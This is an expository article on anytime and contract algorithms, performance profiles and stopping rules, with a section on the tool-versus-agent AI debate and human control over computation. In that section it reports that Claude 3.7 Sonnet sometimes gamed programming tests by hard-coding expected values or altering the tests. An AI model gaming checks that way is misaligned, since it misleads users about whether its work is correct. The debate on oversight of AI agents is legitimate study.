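# Anytime and Contract Algorithms: Leaving the Decision When to Stop Computing with the User

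## What are anytime and contract algorithms?

An anytime algorithm is a problem-solving procedure that returns a rough answer after a short run and a better one after a longer run, so whoever calls it can trade time for quality. An ordinary algorithm, such as one that sorts a list or finds the shortest route across a map, runs to its end and returns one answer, and a person who stops it halfway usually gets nothing. Computer scientists developed anytime algorithms in the late 1980s, largely for robots and medical decision systems that had to act before a full computation could finish.

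These algorithms are useful not only when there is a deadline but also when the optimal answer is infeasible to compute or not worth the expense. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, gives real-time diagnosis and mobile robot control as examples of such fields. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, a salesman must visit every city on a list once and return home by the shortest tour. With only 20 cities, there are about 60 quadrillion possible tours. A delivery firm with such a list needs a decent route before its vans leave, because it can't use a slightly shorter one found after they have gone.

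### Interruptible and contract algorithms

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein distinguished two kinds of anytime algorithm, and Zilberstein restates the distinction in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (1994). A user can stop an interruptible algorithm at any moment, without warning, and still get an answer. A contract algorithm takes its total running time as an input at the start. Like an interruptible algorithm, it gives better answers with more time, but it may give no usable answer if someone stops it early.

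On a plot of answer quality against time, the whole curve for an interruptible algorithm can describe a single run, since there is an answer to inspect at every point. For a contract algorithm, each point on the curve is the end of a different run, started with a different time allowance.

Any interruptible algorithm can therefore serve as a contract algorithm. A user with 60 seconds can start it, set an alarm, and take the current answer when the alarm rings. A contract algorithm can't always serve as an interruptible one, because it may spend most of its time on preparatory work that produces a result only at the end. Zilberstein mentions an automated repair system with two stages, diagnosis and then treatment. Suppose, for illustration, that the quality of the diagnosis after t seconds is 1 − e^(−t), that the quality of the treatment plan after t seconds of its own is 1 − e^(−t/2), and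 that the overall quality is their sum. By Zilberstein's formula for such a pair, the best way to divide ten seconds is 3.8 for diagnosis and 6.2 for treatment, while the best way to divide three seconds is about 1.5 for each. How long to spend on diagnosis therefore depends on the total time available. A user who grants ten seconds but stops the program after three interrupts it during diagnosis and gets no treatment plan.

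Interruptible algorithms suit many applications better, but programmers find them harder to build, which is one reason contract algorithms exist. A standard method turns a contract algorithm into an interruptible one, but the result takes longer to run. Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, explains in the revised text of his 1987 workshop paper, *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, that a method that keeps producing useful partial results is typically slower to solve the problem completely than one that does not.

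Some authors reserve "anytime" for interruptible algorithms. Hawes, writing about planners for believable simulated characters, defines an anytime algorithm as one that an outsider can interrupt at any time, and adds that such a planner gives the agent using it "complete control over the planning process". "Complete" is too strong, because the power to interrupt lets the agent decide only when planning ends, not what the planner works on until then. Zilberstein's wider sense covers both interruptible and contract algorithms, so it usefully groups all the algorithms whose running time an outsider can set.

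### A tour and a sliding puzzle

Randomised tour improvement is a simple interruptible algorithm for the travelling salesman problem. It begins with any tour, such as the cities in alphabetical order. It then repeatedly picks two legs of the tour at random, removes them, and reconnects the two pieces in the only other way that makes a single loop. If the new tour is shorter, the algorithm keeps it; otherwise it restores the old one.

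Suppose four cities, A to D, lie in order at the corners of a square with one-kilometre sides. The tour A–C–B–D–A uses both diagonals and is 4.83 kilometres long. Replacing the diagonals with two sides gives A–B–C–D–A, which is 4 kilometres long, the shortest possible tour. Each step takes little computation, however many cities there are, because only two legs change and the program only has to compare their old lengths with the new ones.

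After every step, the algorithm has a complete, valid tour in memory that is never longer than the one before. Interruptibility requires only this, so the algorithm is interruptible even though it may never find the best tour. On larger maps, it can reach a tour that no exchange of two legs will shorten, even though a quite different tour would be shorter. Running it longer after that doesn't improve the result.

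RTA* (Real-Time A*) is a contract search algorithm that Korf applied to sliding-tile puzzles in *Real-Time Heuristic Search* in 1988. In the Fifteen Puzzle, numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four frame with one empty square until they reach a target arrangement. Older methods such as A* computed the whole solution before making the first move, which took far too long on big puzzles. RTA* looks ahead a fixed number of moves, makes one move, and looks ahead again.

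In each lookahead, the program explores sequences of moves from every position next to the current one, down to the chosen depth. It scores each position at that depth by adding the moves needed to get there to an estimate of the moves still to come (the sum, over all tiles, of each tile's distance from its target square). Each neighbouring position takes the lowest score found beneath it, and the program moves to the neighbour with the lowest score. It stores the second-lowest score with the position it has just left, as an estimate of the moves needed to reach the goal from there if it goes back. Korf proved that these stored estimates prevent endless circling, so RTA* reaches the goal if the puzzle has finitely many positions and the goal is reachable from all of them.

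The time allowance sets the depth, which Korf describes as "determined by the computational resources available". His averages over a thousand puzzles give an idea of how much computation each depth requires and what benefit it brings.

| Puzzle | Lookahead depth | Positions generated per move | Solution length | Optimal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tiles | 10 | 92 | 42 | 21 |
| 15 tiles | 22 | 2,622 | 106 | 53 |
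| 24 tiles | 25 | 4,057 | about 400 | about 100 (estimate) |

On a machine that generates 10,000 positions a second, a lookahead to depth 22 in the Fifteen Puzzle takes roughly a quarter of a second per move. If someone stops the lookahead halfway, the program has scores for only some of the neighbouring positions, and the best move may lead to one it hasn't scored. The figures are also averages, so some lookaheads will overrun, and a contract algorithm that converts time into a depth setting will meet its time limit only approximately.

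### How good is a partial answer, and what is it worth?

Zilberstein lists three measures of an answer's quality that have proved useful. Certainty is the degree of confidence that the answer is correct. In a common randomised test for prime numbers, for example, each round that a number passes cuts the chance of a wrong verdict by at least three quarters, so ten rounds bring it below one in a million. Accuracy is how close the answer is to the exact one, as with a square root computed to more and more decimal places. Specificity is the level of detail in an answer that is correct at every stage, as when a diagnosis narrows from "infection" to "bacterial infection" to a named species.

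A person deciding whether to stop needs to know the quality of the current result during the run. This requires quality to be recognisable as well as measurable. Quality is measurable if someone can determine it at all, even if that takes days. It is recognisable if the program or its user can determine it easily while the algorithm is running. For the travelling salesman, quality naturally means how close the tour comes to the shortest one. Researchers can measure this on test maps by computing the shortest tour beforehand, but during a real run nobody knows its length. The user can see that the tour has shrunk from 5,200 kilometres to 4,100, but not whether the shortest tour is 4,050 or 3,000.

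When to stop also depends on time, because delay makes an answer less valuable. A time-dependent utility, U(q, t), gives the worth of an answer of quality q delivered at time t. A convenient form is the separable one, U(q, t) = V(q) − C(t), where V(q) is the value of the quality and C(t) is the cost of the time.

*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) applies this form to a medical decision in which the patient loses a fixed amount, c, for every second of delay. The value of the answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), which rises quickly and then levels off towards 1, and the loss from delay is ct. The best time to stop is when the two slopes are equal, at t = ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, that is 9.16 seconds, for a net utility of 0.23. If c doubles to 0.08, the best time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net utility to 0.02. With c at 0.04, a run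 of 30 seconds gives an answer with a value of 0.95 but a loss of 1.20, so the patient would have been better off with no computation at all.

The separable form assumes that a second of delay removes the same amount of value from a good answer as from a poor one, which is often untrue. Horvitz had earlier described an intensive-care system that must estimate the probability of a lung condition before committing to a costly treatment. For that system, he multiplied the answer's value by a factor that shrinks from one towards zero as time passes, so a more valuable answer loses more from the same delay. The separable form also fails when there is a hard deadline, because a late answer loses all its value, and a better answer therefore loses more.

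### Where the idea came from

An unfinished result, such as a half-sorted file, is often worth something. Horvitz argued in 1987 that complexity theorists, by studying how long an algorithm takes to finish, treated a result as worth everything or nothing. He called for methods with "timewise refinement", and later for "flexible" computation, which should have three properties: small cuts in time cause only small losses of value, more time never makes the result worse, and with enough time the result converges on the ideal one. By 1990 Horvitz and Breese were using "flexible" and "anytime" interchangeably.

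The second word, *anytime*, came from Dean and Boddy (1988) at Brown University. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, they imagined a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects emerge from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot must classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the belt may speed up and several objects may arrive together. A procedure that gives an answer only after a fixed time is adequate when the time available hardly varies. When the time varies a lot, the robot does better with anytime algorithms, which it can suspend and resume with little overhead, which return some answer whenever they stop, and whose answers improve steadily. This description fits only the interruptible kind.

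Engineers of real-time systems developed a similar idea to deal with missed deadlines. In a hard real-time system, a late result counts as a fault. In 1987, Liu, Lin and Natarajan's *Scheduling Real-Time, Periodic Jobs Using Imprecise Results* proposed delivering a poorer result on time instead. It describes a "monotone process" as one whose accuracy never falls as it runs. Its model is more explicit than Dean and Boddy's that a result is unacceptable until the process has run for some minimum time. A later University of Illinois dissertation, *Scheduling hard real-time jobs that allow imprecise results*, built this requirement into the task by splitting it into a mandatory part that must finish and an optional part that reduces the remaining error.

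### Three places for the stopping decision

The user can decide how long a computation runs, or the decision can be left to a separate program that watches the algorithm (a monitor) or to a rule inside the algorithm. Zilberstein notes that people had always interrupted programs, either because they no longer needed the result or because something more urgent needed the machine. Anytime algorithms added another reason, that the person or program receiving the result considers it good enough. The user can also decide how long a contract algorithm runs, but must do so before it starts.

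In Concord, the experimental system that Liu and colleagues built, the decision to stop can be made in more than one place. One small routine finds a root of an equation by Newton's method, which improves a guess by repeating one formula. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, the successive guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422. A test inside the loop ends the run when the error falls within a set tolerance. The scheduler, a separate program, can end it sooner if the deadline arrives. A supervisor program then passes the latest recorded guess and estimates of its error to the program that asked for the root, which decides whether to accept it. The estimates are meant to make the quality of the result recognisable, so that the program does not have to guess whether it is good enough.

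When a program decides when to stop computing, people still contribute to the decision, but they do so in advance. In Horvitz's intensive-care example, an experienced physician states how quickly an answer loses value with delay, while engineers are still building the system. The system later combines this information with the expected progress of its calculation to work out the best time to stop, and acts on the result without asking anyone at the bedside.

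## Why does it matter who decides when a computation stops?

Horvitz's intensive-care system decides when to stop calculating and then acts on the result. People could do either themselves, and writers on AI have disagreed for more than a decade about what would be lost if they did. These writers usually frame the choice as between tool AI, which gives people information to act on, and agent AI, which chooses and carries out actions itself. Defenders of agents argue that a program reasons better when it controls its own computation, including when to stop.

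### Karnofsky's tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tools while explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. The institute's researchers expected AI to become far more capable than people, and wanted to work out beforehand how to give it a goal that was safe for humanity. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from such a system above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

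Karnofsky's alternative was software like Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky divided the work of a program into two steps. The program first calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays that action, with the alternatives and their likely results, whereas an agent carries it out. As long as programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instructions to carry out the action. IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score for each.

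Critics told Karnofsky that a powerful AI would have to gather data and improve its own code, both of which look like the work of an agent. He answered that a tool could take its data as given and recommend what else to collect, and that it could improve itself for a set number of rounds or until it reached a set level of ability. The number of rounds is a limit fixed in advance, as with a contract algorithm, and checking for the level of ability is a stopping test based on quality. So his defence of tools already relied on people being able to say beforehand when a computation should end.

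Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had earlier rejected a similar idea. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of Karnofsky's argument with readers' comments, reproduces his reply that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", and that it has to plan what to learn and search an enormous space of possible answers. Karnofsky found this vague and objected that it ignored the example of ordinary software.

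### Gwern Branwen's case for agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* supplied much of the detail that Yudkowsky's reply lacked. It begins with the economic argument that the slowest step in a process limits the whole, however fast the other steps become (computer engineers call the exact version Amdahl's law). If a human overseer accounts for half the time a high-speed trading firm spends on each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed.

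Human checking also helps less as programs improve. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Branwen, human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced click, decided more and more games from about 2007.

Branwen's more original claim is that agents will also be better than tools at working out the answer, the part of the job that Karnofsky gave to tools. A program can learn far more from some data points than from others, and some questions need far more computation than others, but a program with a fixed procedure uses as much computation on an easy case as on a hard one. An algorithm that has learned to choose actions can use the same skill to choose which parts of an input to examine, which examples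 to learn from, when to consult a database and how long to keep computing.

The last step, which Branwen calls a "trivial proof", is that an agent can never do worse than a tool. An agent can match the tool by only answering questions when action is useless, and it does better when action helps.

### Can more options make the result worse?

Let T be the set of behaviours open to a tool, A the larger set open to an agent, and U(b) the worth of behaviour b to the user. Since A contains T, the maximum of U over A is at least the maximum of U over T. This inequality compares the best behaviour in each set, but the user gets whatever behaviour training happens to produce, which can fall short of the best in two ways.

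An agent may not have learned when not to look things up. Suppose that looking things up raises a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points on 30% of questions but distracts it on the other 70%, lowering accuracy by 5 points. Compared with never looking things up, doing so only when it helps raises overall accuracy by 3 points, while always doing so lowers it by half a point.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Tools All We Need?* that giving language-model agents external tools, meaning other programs they can call, does not always improve their reasoning. The position paper *Agents Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary* (2026) treats both "overthinking" and "overacting" as miscalibrated decisions. It proposes that an agent should call an external tool only if its own reasoning can't resolve what it is uncertain about.

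Branwen allows for this. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where action is useless, and a long enough horizon to benefit from its experiments. Branwen also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. So the claim is about how agents turn out after plenty of training, and it is plausible as far as learning goes.

More training doesn't help with the other problem, which is that the agent's objective may differ from the user's. The medical calculation of Horvitz and Breese shows how this can happen with the stopping decision alone. Suppose each second of delay really costs the patient 0.08, so that the calculation should stop after 2.23 seconds, but the designers of a monitor have put the cost at 0.04. The monitor is free to choose any running time, and it lets the calculation run for 9.16 seconds, which gives an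 answer worth 0.60 and a loss from delay of 0.73. The patient ends up 0.13 worse off than with no calculation at all. A doctor who set a two-second limit and went to do something else would have got a better result, even though the monitor could have chosen two seconds too. (The doctor may also misjudge the cost, of course.)

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example from practice in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in early 2025, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values or altering the tests instead of solving the problem. A tool that only writes code for others to run could do the first, but altering the tests requires permission to change files, so here an extra option did make things worse for the user.

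### Leaving only the running time with the user

Branwen is right that a computation should run longer on some problems than on others, but the program need not set the running time. With an anytime or contract algorithm, only the user can adjust it.

If the user and a monitor had the same information, reacted equally fast and applied the same rule, the result would not depend on which of them ended the run. A monitor's advantage must come from having more information, reacting faster or using a better rule, all of which researchers can measure.

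The proposal also weakens the complaint that keeping people in the loop slows it down. If someone spends a minute choosing a time limit for a program that then runs 10,000 times, that adds an average of six milliseconds per run. Interrupting by hand takes far more time because a person has to watch every run. People may not choose good limits, however. Branwen quotes a talk in which Jeff Dean of Google proposes that machine learning take over the settings that engineers leave to users, who mostly keep the defaults.

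The proposal does not cover the rest of computation control, which includes what to compute next, which method to use and how to divide effort among parts of a problem. Branwen's list of the choices an agent can make has one entry for "amount of computation" and others for memory, training examples, the design of the network and experiments in the outside world. Even the entry for computation is ambiguous, since some neural networks adjust how long they compute on each input within whatever total the user allows.

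Two of Branwen's examples from statistics show the difference. The first is the sequential trial, which can often stop after a fraction of the subjects a fixed-size trial needs. Suppose a trial of 100 patients counts a drug as a success if at least 60 recover. Once 60 have recovered, or 41 have not, the remaining patients can't change the verdict. If the drug works for 90% of patients, the trial can end after about 67. The saving comes entirely from stopping early, and a person reading the results can get all of it.

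The second is active learning, in which a program chooses its own data. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it halves the range each time and needs ten tests. If it tests at random, it needs about 2,000. After ten random tests, the range has shrunk on average only to about a sixth of its original size. The user can't make up the difference by choosing when to stop, because the gain comes from choosing where to test.

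### Forklifts and services

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, doubts that intelligence and agency have to come together. His *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) compares intelligence with physical strength. The strength athlete Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram frame for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but when he drives a forklift he is stronger than she is. He argues that GPT models are like the forklift. Their developers train them mainly to predict how a text continues, which covers almost any problem someone can pose in writing. A person or another program then supplies the goal.

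The argument is strongest on how much computation training takes. Barak estimated that 99.9% of the computation went into prediction, with only a little further training to turn the predictor into a chatbot or a trading agent. A model can't take trillions of learning steps by acting in the world and waiting each time to see what happens. On this view, tools and agents specialise, and most of an agent's intelligence comes from a part that has no goals.

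His percentage describes the models of 2023. Developers have since put much more effort into training by trial and error, so it is probably lower now. Barak also expects people to build agents, doesn't insist on keeping a human in the loop, and doesn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. The driver of the forklift may itself be an AI, so his argument supports keeping the stopping decision outside the predictor, but not necessarily with a human.

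*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) responds to the economic argument for building one all-purpose agent. Buyers want services, such as a car that drives itself or the design of a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. The general ability they need is developing new services, which automated research can provide without an all-purpose agent that rewrites itself. Any technique good enough to build such an agent could more easily build the services. Some of these services would also be agents, but with tasks bounded in time, scope and resources. Because developers compete and have to pay for computing time, they will leave out abilities that the task doesn't require.

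Drexler accepts that machines will take over fast decisions, as in missile defence and financial trading. But in strategy, he argues, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options to people. American planners have revised nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for a response within minutes because they have made the decisions in advance, much as a user does by setting a time limit. Drexler's argument answers Branwen's point about speed well where people can foresee the kinds of case that will arise. It is weaker as a forecast, because Drexler himself thinks that someone will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it, and he finds no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents.

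### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now sell agents, and Yudkowsky and Soares take this as confirmation. In their supplement they argue that companies build agents because customers and investors want them, and that training for effectiveness pushes models toward acting as agents whether or not anyone intends it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) opposes this trend on the grounds that the more control people cede to a system, the more it can do outside the limits they have set.

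*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, the most developed recent proposal for AI that works as a tool. Scientist AI is a program that takes a question and returns a probability. Its training rewards it for fitting a fixed body of evidence and never for what happens after someone uses a prediction. Ordinary code that people can inspect surrounds the predictor, and it withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

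Bengio and colleagues also answer the objection that agents would outcompete such a system. They say the surrounding code, or people, can run searches and call other programs, while the predictor itself has no goals. Even a learned component may choose which searches to run, provided that its success is judged by how much it improves the prediction and not by some effect on the world. This is a better answer to Yudkowsky than Karnofsky gave, because it lets a program have goals about how to think without having goals about anything else. A tool could therefore keep a good deal of computation control. But they leave the design of a full agent on these lines to later work, so whether one could compete is still unknown.

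### What can evidence about stopping settle?

Researchers can measure how much utility is lost when the user controls the running time by running one algorithm on the same problems with a limit set beforehand, with a user who may interrupt, and with a monitor, then comparing the average time-dependent utility. If user-set limits achieved 95% of the monitor's utility, the choice of running time would give people little reason to hand over authority, and Branwen's argument about reasoning would have to rest on the other choices. If they achieved half, the argument would be stronger even without counting those choices.

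No such experiment can show whether buyers will prefer agents anyway, or whether training gives a model unintended goals. Control over running time also doesn't make the answer safe to follow. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, argues that a capable tool, asked for the best plan to reach almost any goal, might recommend turning it into an agent with that goal. One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would simply stop. Another replied that it could still suggest such a plan before stopping. Existing tools can also have large effects through their users. Branwen points out that when enough drivers follow Google Maps' routes, traffic in an area can get worse, even though the program only displays directions.

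## What does a performance profile tell the person who sets the time?

A performance profile gives the answer quality to expect after each amount of running time, as a curve or a table, based on earlier runs of the same algorithm on sample problems. The person who sets the time can use it to estimate how good the answer will be after one minute, ten minutes or an hour, which they would otherwise have to guess. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues, 2026) explains that in work comparing solvers, the phrase has a second meaning and refers to how each solver's time compares with the fastest solver's.

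### From sample runs to a curve

In his 1996 article, Zilberstein built a profile for randomised tour improvement, an algorithm that shortens a tour by exchanging two legs at a time. He ran it many times on random maps of 50 cities and measured quality as the percentage by which the tour had shrunk from its starting length. A plot of quality against running time, with one point for each run, is the quality map. The profile is the average quality at each time, and a smooth curve fitted through those averages is easier to store and calculate with. This measure of quality doesn't require knowing the shortest tour, but it also depends on the starting tour, since a short one leaves less room for improvement.

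*Anytime Algorithm Development Tools* (Grass and Zilberstein, 1995) describes a system that automates most of this work. The programmer supplies the algorithm's smallest improvement step, a function that generates sample problems like those expected in real use, and a function that scores the output. The system first solves a few problems to estimate how long the algorithm usually takes to finish, which sets the time range of a table. It then runs the algorithm on many more problems and counts how often each quality level occurs at each time. For an algorithm that sorts a list of 200 numbers, it ran 200 trials and filled a table of 20 run times by 20 quality levels. Each column shows the spread of results at one time, so a user can see the bad cases as well as the average.

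How useful a profile is depends on its scoring function. Grass and Zilberstein sorted numbers from largest to smallest and scored a list by the percentage of numbers smaller than their left neighbour. A shuffled list therefore scores about 50. The list 100, 99, …, 1, 200, 199, …, 101 scores 99.5 because only one number is larger than its left neighbour, but none of the 200 numbers is in the right place. Someone who wanted the ten largest numbers and stopped the program at 99.5 could get ten wrong ones.

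Runs that produce no answer also belong in the average. Rascoussier and colleagues give them the worst possible score, since leaving them out would make the algorithm look better than it is. They also check every solution themselves. In their vehicle-routing experiments, some solvers used a simplified model of travel times and returned routes that were feasible in the model but not in the original problem.

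A user with a deadline wants to know how good the answer will be by then, while a user who needs a certain quality wants to know how many runs reach it by a given time. The average curve doesn't answer the second question, because it may pass a 30% reduction at two minutes even though a third of the runs take more than five. Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*, describe the standard tool for both questions, the empirical attainment function, which estimates the probability that an algorithm reaches at least a given quality within a given budget.

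### Three kinds of profile

The expected profile, Q(t), is the average quality after running time t. A user who knows only the type of problem can use it to decide how long to let the program run. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, use a fuller version, Pr(q | t), which gives the probability of each quality level q after time t. The best fixed running time is the one that maximises the average of U(q, t) over those probabilities. The fuller version matters when value isn't proportional to quality. If a delivery route is worthless unless it fits into one driver's shift, an even chance of an excellent route or a useless one is better than the certainty of a route that runs ten minutes over.

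Many programs work on the output of another program, so the quality of their results also depends on the quality of that input. The conditional profile, Pr(q_out | q_in, t), gives the probability of each output quality for a given input quality and running time. Zilberstein draws its averages as a family of curves, one for each input quality. Grass and Zilberstein measured such a profile for a program that picks jobs from a list sorted by finishing time. They tested it on lists with sorting scores from 50 to 99 and found that the results varied much more when the list was badly sorted. A user can consult such a profile to decide whether to spend the next second on sorting or picking.

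The dynamic profile, Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt), helps a user who already has an answer decide whether to wait for a better one. It gives the probability that an answer of quality q_i will reach quality q_j after a further time Δt. Suppose a tour is now 30% shorter than at the start. In past runs that had reached the same reduction, another minute brought no change in 60% of cases, raised the reduction to 35% in 30% of cases, and raised it to 40% in the remaining 10%. The expected gain is 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.5 percentage points. If the user considers a minute's delay as bad as losing two points of quality, it is worth waiting.

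This only works if the user can see a measure of quality that predicts further progress. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that the raw length of a tour is a poor guide, because the length of the shortest tour differs from map to map.

Even with the right measure, a dynamic profile gives the same forecast for a run that has stood at 30% for five minutes and a run that has just climbed there from 20%, although the climbing run probably has better prospects. Larson and Sandholm (2004), in *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control*, therefore record the whole sequence of qualities in a tree, with a branch for each course that past runs took. Each forecast then rests on fewer past runs, because it uses only those with the same history.

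### How much does a rough choice cost?

Suppose quality follows the curve Q(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), where λ sets how fast the answer improves, and each minute of computing reduces utility by c. As in the medical example of Horvitz and Breese, the utility, 1 − e^(−λt) − ct, is highest at t* = ln(λ/c)/λ. If c is at least λ, the program shouldn't run at all, because utility falls from the start.

With λ = 1 and c = 0.1, the best time is about 2.3 minutes.

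| Running time (minutes) | Quality | Cost of time | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 (half the best time) | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 1.73 (25% too short) | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| 2.30 (best time) | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 2.88 (25% too long) | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 4.61 (double the best time) | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Stopping at half the best time loses 15% of the utility, and running for twice the best time loses 21%. Stopping 25% too early or too late loses only 2 or 3%, and a user who rounds to two minutes gets 99% of the maximum. Near the best time, the gain from another second almost equals the loss from waiting for it, so running for that second changes the utility very little.

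A wrong profile does surprisingly little damage here too. If the problem improves twice or half as fast as the profile predicts, a limit of 2.3 minutes still achieves about 95% of the utility of the ideal limit for that problem. This supports leaving the running time with the user, but it depends on waiting reducing utility fairly slowly. With c = 0.5, the best time is 0.69 minutes and the utility is only 0.15. Doubling the time then cuts the utility to 0.06.

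The curve in this example has diminishing returns. The first minute adds 0.63 to the quality, the second 0.23 and the third 0.09. Larson and Sandholm's runs on a routing problem had roughly this shape, with large savings in distance early on and small ones later. Diminishing returns also make it easier to decide during a run whether to stop. Hansen and Zilberstein proved that looking one step ahead is enough if the expected gain from a step never grows as the answer improves, the penalty for the time a step takes never falls, and checking takes negligible time. One step is enough because, under these conditions, if the next step isn't worth taking, no later step will be either.

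### Plateaus and jumps

Many algorithms don't improve so smoothly. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) treats the exponential curve as an ideal and contrasts it with a more realistic profile and with the profile of a "one shot" algorithm, which gives no result until it finishes.

An average can hide the difference completely. An algorithm might return nothing until it finds a perfect answer, which takes one minute on average, with the same chance of success in every second until then. After t minutes, a fraction 1 − e^(−t) of the runs have succeeded, so the expected profile is exactly the smooth curve used above, yet no single run has diminishing returns. A user who sets a limit of 2.3 minutes gets a perfect answer in about 90% of runs and nothing in the rest.

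A user who watches the run should stop the smooth algorithm at 2.3 minutes. If the jumping algorithm has found nothing by then, the user should keep waiting until the answer appears, because the algorithm's prospects are the same as at the start and each extra minute reduces utility by only 0.1. A dynamic profile would show this because it separates the runs that have succeeded from those still at zero.

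Real algorithms can mislead users in the same way. Hansen and Zilberstein cite a method for calculating probabilities whose expected improvement is flat over the next few steps but substantial later, so a user who looks only one step ahead stops too early. Machine learning researchers draw similar curves of a model's error against the amount of training data. Earlier work on a database of these curves had concluded that the large majority were well-behaved, with errors that fell steadily and by ever smaller amounts. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) calls that conclusion premature and documents exceptions, including sudden improvements. These curves show the effect of more data rather than more running time on one problem, but the exceptions are a reason not to assume that an unmeasured performance profile is smooth.

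A plateau can also mean that the solver has already found the best solution. According to *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), solvers that divide a problem into ever smaller parts often find the best solution long before they can prove it is the best. When the answer stops improving, the user can't tell whether the solver is stuck or just finishing its proof.

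### When the profile doesn't fit the problem

A profile describes the problems used to build it. Larson and Sandholm built their routing profile by drawing random sets of 60 deliveries from the records of a single dispatch centre with 15 trucks. A firm with longer distances or tighter loads might see a different curve. It also isn't obvious how many samples are enough. When Wurth and colleagues repeatedly compared the same algorithms, the number of problems they needed for a confident verdict varied severalfold, depending on which problems came up.

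Problems also differ within a sample, and an average fits some types of problem better than others. Larson and Sandholm used the average curve to fix a running time in advance and compared the results with those from the best stopping times in hindsight. In factory scheduling, the fixed time always achieved at least 95% of the best possible result, but in routing it achieved as little as 68% at some costs of computing time. They suggest that the best stopping time varied less among scheduling problems than among routing problems.

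The profile also depends on the computer. In the smooth example, a machine half as fast halves λ. Rascoussier and colleagues say that a study should state its time limit, which work counts towards it, the number of parallel threads and the class of machine. The solvers in their experiments knew the time limit beforehand and could adapt their search to it, so the first five minutes of an hour-long run are a poor guide to a run with a five-minute limit. The same is true of any contract algorithm.

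In *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (2018), Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein noted that compiling a performance profile often requires solving more than a thousand problems, which can take days or weeks of computing. Larson and Sandholm used 1,000 problems for routing and 10,000 for scheduling. When they tried smaller samples, some with only 50 problems, the stopping decisions got worse. Anyone who changes the algorithm or the computer has to compile a new profile. Because the algorithm has to run to completion on each sample problem, nobody can build a complete profile for problems too hard to finish.

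Newer methods that learn when to stop still have this last difficulty. The system in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* also trains on solved problems similar to those it will be used on, so it speeds up work on problems that solvers can already handle. A firm that plans similar routes every morning can justify the work of building a profile because it will use the profile for years. Someone with one unusual problem has no sample of similar solved problems and needs another source of information.

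### Forecasting from the run in progress

The current run is evidence about how the current problem behaves, and Svegliato and colleagues use it in place of a profile. About every tenth of a second, their monitor records the quality of the latest answer. After each recording, it fits a curve of the form θ₁g(t + θ₂) + θ₃ to all the qualities recorded so far in the run. Here g is a standard shape that flattens out, such as the arctangent, and the three θs stretch and shift it to match the data. The rest of the fitted curve is the forecast of the quality of later answers.

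The monitor has to measure the quality of a solution during the run. For the travelling salesman problem, Svegliato and colleagues divide the length of the shortest road network that connects all the cities by the length of the current tour. The network is quick to compute, and its length is a lower bound on the length of any tour, because removing one leg from a tour leaves a network that still connects all the cities. If the network is 3,600 kilometres long, the user knows that the tour that shrank from 5,200 kilometres to 4,100 is at most 14% longer than the shortest tour, even though the length of the shortest tour is unknown.

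On maps of 50 to 90 cities, the largest gap between the forecast and the actual course of the run started below 21% and ended below 7%. *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (2026) reports the same pattern for forecasts of when a solver will finish, based on the solver's own log. On 100 delivery problems with 35 customers each, the average relative error was about 15% halfway through the run and 7% nine-tenths of the way through, when the user has little left to decide.

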